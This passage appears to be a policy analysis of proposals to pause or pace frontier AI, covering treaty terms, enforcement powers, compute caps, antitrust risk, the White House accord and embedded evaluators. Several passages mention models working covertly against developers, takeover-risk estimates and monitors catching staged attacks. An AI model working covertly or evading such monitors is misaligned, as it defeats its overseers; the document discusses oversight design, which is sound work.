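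Members could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke based this period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre had taken about four months, so a longer notice period might let the outsider overtake them. About 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

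Four months is very little security for a treaty meant to last five years. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar withdrawal clause, citing the threat from terrorists and rogue states, and many countries still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI changes so quickly that a government that simply regretted joining could probably find an extraordinary event to justify leaving. Finke would leave out the clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

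### Pacing or pausing

Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and it can be built safely. The first reason depends on who would join a pause, while the other two would apply even if everyone did. The blogger thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included all the relevant countries would be desirable. If so, his disagreement with supporters of a pause is mainly about diplomacy and enforcement. If not, he needs to explain why researchers could not make good use of a complete halt when he thinks they could do so much with an extra year or two.

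The concern about China is a stronger objection to a long American pause than to a short one. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, so a year-long pause by the United States alone could use it up. Repeated short waits might also use it up. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, three in a row would add up to about nine months. The real delay would be smaller, because developers could keep training with help from older models.

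Amodei also wants to preserve the lead by slowing China. The Business Times reports that he backs three export bills, including an 18-month ban on selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell AI chips. That ban would also be a temporary moratorium, and chipmakers could reasonably ask for its exit condition.

Many critics find pacing too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They think Amodei's plan could let companies carry on dangerously with official approval. Casar prefers to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". But the difficulty Westover and Sheffield describe also affects pauses, because if nobody can tell which models are dangerous, nobody can tell when a pause should end.

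Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. According to Common Dreams, Bullock said that the company's lobbyists had promoted just one federal bill, which would let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Anthropic could answer this criticism by supporting a bill that includes the halting power its chief executive now recommends.

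Other critics think the proposals would help Anthropic too much. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* similarly argues that the cost of complying with pacing rules would keep out new companies, while Anthropic and other established developers could afford it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off.

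The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and outside evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income, although rules that apply only to frontier developers would spare most start-ups. A waiting period, by contrast, restricts whichever company has the newest model. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would often have to wait while weaker rivals caught up. A freeze on all releases would do more to protect a company's lead, but Amodei has not asked for one. Le Pogam's objection is harder to answer, and applies to any moratorium that officials can renew on their own.

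### Governments and voters

The two governments that matter most, the US and China, have not accepted a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global rule-making.

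China's suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while denying it chips. Yet the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline is far from a treaty like Finke's, but it could give both sides some practice in sharing the kind of evidence such a treaty would need.

In September the Los Angeles Times wrote that the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democratic victories in November improved the prospects for safety legislation generally, according to The Business Times, but Trump could still veto it. A narrow rule such as a waiting period seems more likely to pass than the whole bill, and Casar thinks a ban limited to recursive self-improvement might win some Republican votes.

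Polls suggest that many Americans would accept a conditional halt. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed "until it is proven safe and controllable", or should never be developed. This figure combines supporters of a pause with supporters of a permanent ban, so it doesn't show how many support each. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026, and the institute had been campaigning for a pause since 2023.

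The condition in the question accounts for much of the support, since few people would want a dangerous technology before anyone had shown it to be safe. Respondents did not have to weigh a long wait against cures they might miss, or decide who would judge the proof of safety. The Israeli experiment by Motsenok and colleagues suggests that the details of a question can change the answer. A more useful poll would describe a particular halt, including its length and what people would give up, and ask whether they would still support it if the research took twice as long as planned.

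## Enforcing a pause and its research purpose

A pause on AI can fail if developers carry on in secret, or if they stop but nobody does the research that justified stopping. Preventing secret work requires legal powers and inspectors. Researchers need money, access to the withheld model, and a reviewer with nothing to gain from the result.

### Who could order a halt today

Congress has never passed a law designed to pause AI. The nearest substitute is export control, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to take two Anthropic models off the market. Such an order can take effect at once, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the law under which courts usually review agency decisions. But the June order barred only foreigners from using the models. A company able to check its users' nationality could keep selling to Americans, and its American engineers could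 keep training new models. If companies prepare for another such order, export control will become less useful for a general pause.

According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the US government could make companies slow down today "with essentially no further preparation". The simplest rule would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The claim is mainly about practicality, and the project accepts that some of its proposals, and a new agency with the power to compel audits, may need approval from Congress.

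The European Commission has a clearer legal power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore keep a model from European customers, but it could not stop an American company from training the model or using it in the United States. Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction, so the Commission would have to add one itself.

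American state laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists requirements for transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omitted this ban. None of these laws explicitly gives officials the power to hold back a model while researchers study it. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a promise to pause in that framework has some legal force, but the developer can rewrite the framework.

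### What inspectors can see

A halt on release is the easiest kind of pause to check, because anyone with an account can see whether a model is on sale. Large training runs also leave traces, since they need thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one for customers.

The AI Futures Project would put auditors inside the companies. Under one of its proposals, a developer would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The auditors would check that the outside customers were genuine, because a developer could otherwise have another firm use the developer's model to generate training data and send the data back. To prevent this, the project would also ban developers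 from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

Internal use is harder to police. Another of the project's proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, three times the longest wait that Amodei suggests. Auditors would have to look at what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. If an engineer asks a new model to speed up code, the result might help customers, the next training run or both. The rule could also reverse the usual order of deployment, because the public might use a new model months before the company's own researchers could.

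Better algorithms are probably the hardest thing to detect, because a researcher can have an idea without using a data centre. The AI Futures Project expects engineers to keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently even under a full pause on training.

The project's preferred long-term system would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps averaging 1% a month for each company. Unlike a limit on computing power, this would reward developers for choosing safer designs. But the estimates would be subjective, and the project warns that officials could use them to punish a company they disliked. A rule that every developer must use 70% of its computing power for customers is harder to abuse in this way.

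### Computing caps and breakout time

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set number of operations. Governments would keep a register of advanced chips, track them from the factory to the user and require sellers to identify their customers. Manufacturers could eventually build limits into the chips themselves, though some of the necessary hardware is not ready. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but regulators can measure it before a dangerous model exists.

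Regulatory proposals often use thresholds of 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of chips. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the training threshold in about 28 hours. Inspectors would therefore need to know about the cluster before the run began.

A fixed cap on computing power becomes looser as algorithms improve. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, then after two years a developer could stay under the cap and still build a model that would once have needed four times as much computing power. Regulators would have to cut the cap by three-quarters to keep the permitted level of ability the same. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the cap when developers reach the same scores on broad tests with less computing power. They note that the European Commission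 can already update its own threshold without a full vote in Parliament. Smaller developers who came under a lower cap might call the change mission creep, so drafters should put the method of revision in the original law.

Another approach would set the limit by "breakout time", an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal under which Iran limited its nuclear programme so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. A September 2026 version for AI would keep permitted models weak enough, and permitted stocks of chips small enough, that a skilled team breaking the rules would need two or three years to develop gravely dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to fully improve itself or to help someone carry out a biological attack. If that estimate proved too optimistic, governments should still have about a year to react. Officials could permit a stronger model if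 they also reduced the number of chips any one organisation could hold.

Breakout time is a good target for enforcement, because it measures how long inspectors would have to catch someone who cheated. A cap set safely below the dangerous level would be of little use if a developer could go from the cap to that level in a month. Inspectors in Iran could estimate breakout time by counting centrifuges and weighing uranium, but estimating it for AI requires a forecast of how quickly each model would help to build the next. Even within the AI Futures Project, members' median forecasts for AI that can fully automate coding range from 2027 to 2030.

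It may also be too late to meet the target. The AI version assumes that full self-improvement could be only a year or two away at the current pace, so it would probably require developers to destroy some of their best existing models. If someone published a better algorithm, officials might have to order more models destroyed. This would be a series of recalls rather than a moratorium, and a company could not know at the start which models it could keep.

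Developers can also prepare for the end of a pause. Finke warned that they might buy chips in its last months, but training data would be easier to stockpile unnoticed. The AI Futures Project expects that companies barred from training might generate data for later use. It also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries would be able to destroy one another's computing power, to deter them from exploiting the idle chips that had accumulated if an international pause collapsed. This seems a dangerous way to protect a safety agreement. Raising the limits gradually after a pause would reduce the reward for stockpiling without this danger.

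### Rivals who keep going

If American companies pause and Chinese companies do not, the American lead will shrink. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at about four to eight months, in line with Finke's estimate of seven, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because a halt would give Chinese developers less to copy. They train models on the output of American models (distillation) and use algorithms that Americans discovered.

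If China needs one year to catch up, a 90-day American halt would use up about a quarter of that time. However, the one-year estimate is a judgement by a group that favours slowing down, and neither country's developers release everything they have.

One of the project's answers to the objection is that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. This is a reasonable exit condition if Congress includes it from the start, but it would let China's progress determine how long the pause lasted. American officials would also need to know what Chinese companies had built but not released.

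A better answer is that the United States could end up with a larger lead if companies used a pause to improve their security. The project believes that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a foreign government, so a company that raced to build a stronger model might soon lose it to China. This argument suits a short pause well, since OpenAI found and fixed serious weaknesses in 11 days. A halt on release would also prevent Chinese developers from distilling the withheld model, because they could not use it, but it would not by itself stop anyone from stealing the model.

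The project also hopes China might follow an American example, but the signs so far are poor. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper *China Daily*, which compared Amodei's September proposal to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

The project estimates that an agreement including China could provide years or even decades of extra time, compared with about one year for an American pause. Such an agreement would also need much stronger verification, because a government can hide data centres or tamper with monitoring equipment in ways that a company probably could not. Countries that had not prepared might have to switch off most of their AI chips until inspectors could check what the chips were doing.

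### Agreements between companies

American companies that agree among themselves to pause may break competition law. Six days after the leaders of four AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. They argue that the rivals agreed to slow down together, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

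Supportive statements on the same day do not prove that the companies made an agreement. An actual agreement to pause would be harder to defend under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei has asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but a waiver for conversations might not cover an agreement to stop work. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning.

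The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, helps lead the administration's AI task force. The commission may therefore be unlikely to challenge cooperation that the White House supports, but private plaintiffs could still sue. A law requiring every developer to pause would largely avoid the risk of antitrust suits, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need to agree with one another.

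### Making sure the research happens

A law can keep a model off the market and still produce no research. California's moratorium on chatbot toys, for example, does not require a study. Drafters who want research results by the end of a pause need to name the questions, fund the work, give researchers access to the withheld model, set reporting dates and appoint an independent reviewer.

Researchers cannot finish answering a question as broad as whether a model is safe. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is assessing four narrower claims in its current work at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo may find the evidence for some of these claims inconclusive, but readers will be able to see which ones.

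Funding has to cover computing power as well as salaries. The AI Futures Project's proposed requirement that companies use 25% of their computing power for safety research would provide plenty, but companies might label ordinary development as safety work. The project would discourage this by making them publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety allowance to make models more capable would then be paying for research that its rivals could use for free. However, companies might keep their most advanced code out of the experiments, making the results less relevant to their best models. The project suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share once the rules work.

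A reporting date is of little use if a developer can delay the research until the pause ends. A law could prevent this by extending the pause by one day for each day the developer denies researchers the access they are due. Delays by officials should not extend the pause, because the government could then prolong it by being slow.

The reviewer should not depend on the developer, which gains from a favourable report. The reviewer also should not be the official who would be blamed for a bad release, or an evaluator whose income depends on the pause continuing. Paying the reviewer a fixed fee regardless of the findings would help.

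### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed developers should have four layers of control: internal controls to monitor each model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check that those controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them as well, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements.

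The companies set dates for these commitments in December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
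| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord does not require a pause, and its audits would not be enough to support one. The auditors must answer a general question, whether a company's controls work, but they have no set date to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and release new models before the auditor finished. The accord also does not require a company to hold back a model if the auditor finds a serious fault.

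Anthropic's delay in pre-training could be an early test. The delay may end in January, and the company should have an outside auditor by then. If the auditor published an opinion on whether Anthropic had done the promised security and alignment work, the decision to resume would rest on more than the company's judgement. The minimum standards for controls are not due until 31 January, which might be too late to help.

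Stronger rules may follow. The administration's task force must report by about the start of February. Its charter proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes independent outside evaluation.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September essay also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. They would check, among other things, whether the company followed its safety commitments, so they could help enforce a halt on internal use as well as do research during it. In October, Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported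 that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of a model's design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that METR may tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees.

These terms resulted from bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

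OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other groups in November. Altman had promised access like that of employees, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall well short of this. The evaluators cannot read staff messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments is not the main task of any of the four groups. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

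The table compares these arrangements with what a research pause would need.

| Requirement | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named questions | Whether controls work | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Four claims about covert misbehaviour |
| Funding | Not specified | METR raises its own | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
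| Access | Not defined | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, data and staff |
| Reporting | No date for auditors to finish | Past reviews came within about three months of Anthropic's reports | Two reports from a four-month project |
| Independence | Each company hires its own auditor | No approval needed; limited redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

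A good moratorium would combine the best access, which METR has at Anthropic, with the clearest questions, which Apollo has at OpenAI. Apollo's four-month project would not fit into Anthropic's minimum delay of six weeks, but METR's work might. Early in 2026 METR reviewed one of Anthropic's reports in about a month, though its reviews of the company's August report did not appear until October and November. Too little time also lowers quality. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than their own.

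The commitments of about $71 million that METR raised in six months give it some independence. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

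Even METR has critics. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies and that METR itself acknowledges strong social ties between their staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The right to publish, which Anthropic granted a month later, partly answers the concern about authority, because expelling evaluators who could tell the public why would embarrass Anthropic.

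Evaluators may also be unable to establish during a pause that a model would behave well after release, which is what matters most. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model's behaviour in other settings. Evaluators could more easily establish that engineers had installed a monitor and that it caught most staged attacks. A law that required proof of good behaviour after release before lifting a pause might keep the pause in place indefinitely.

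Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in large banks. But bank supervisors have a legal right to be there, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. Congress could give AI evaluators a similar right of access and require a regulator to respond publicly to their findings within a fixed time. A developer could then no longer end an inspection because it disliked the results, and the evaluators would not have to decide for themselves when a pause should end.
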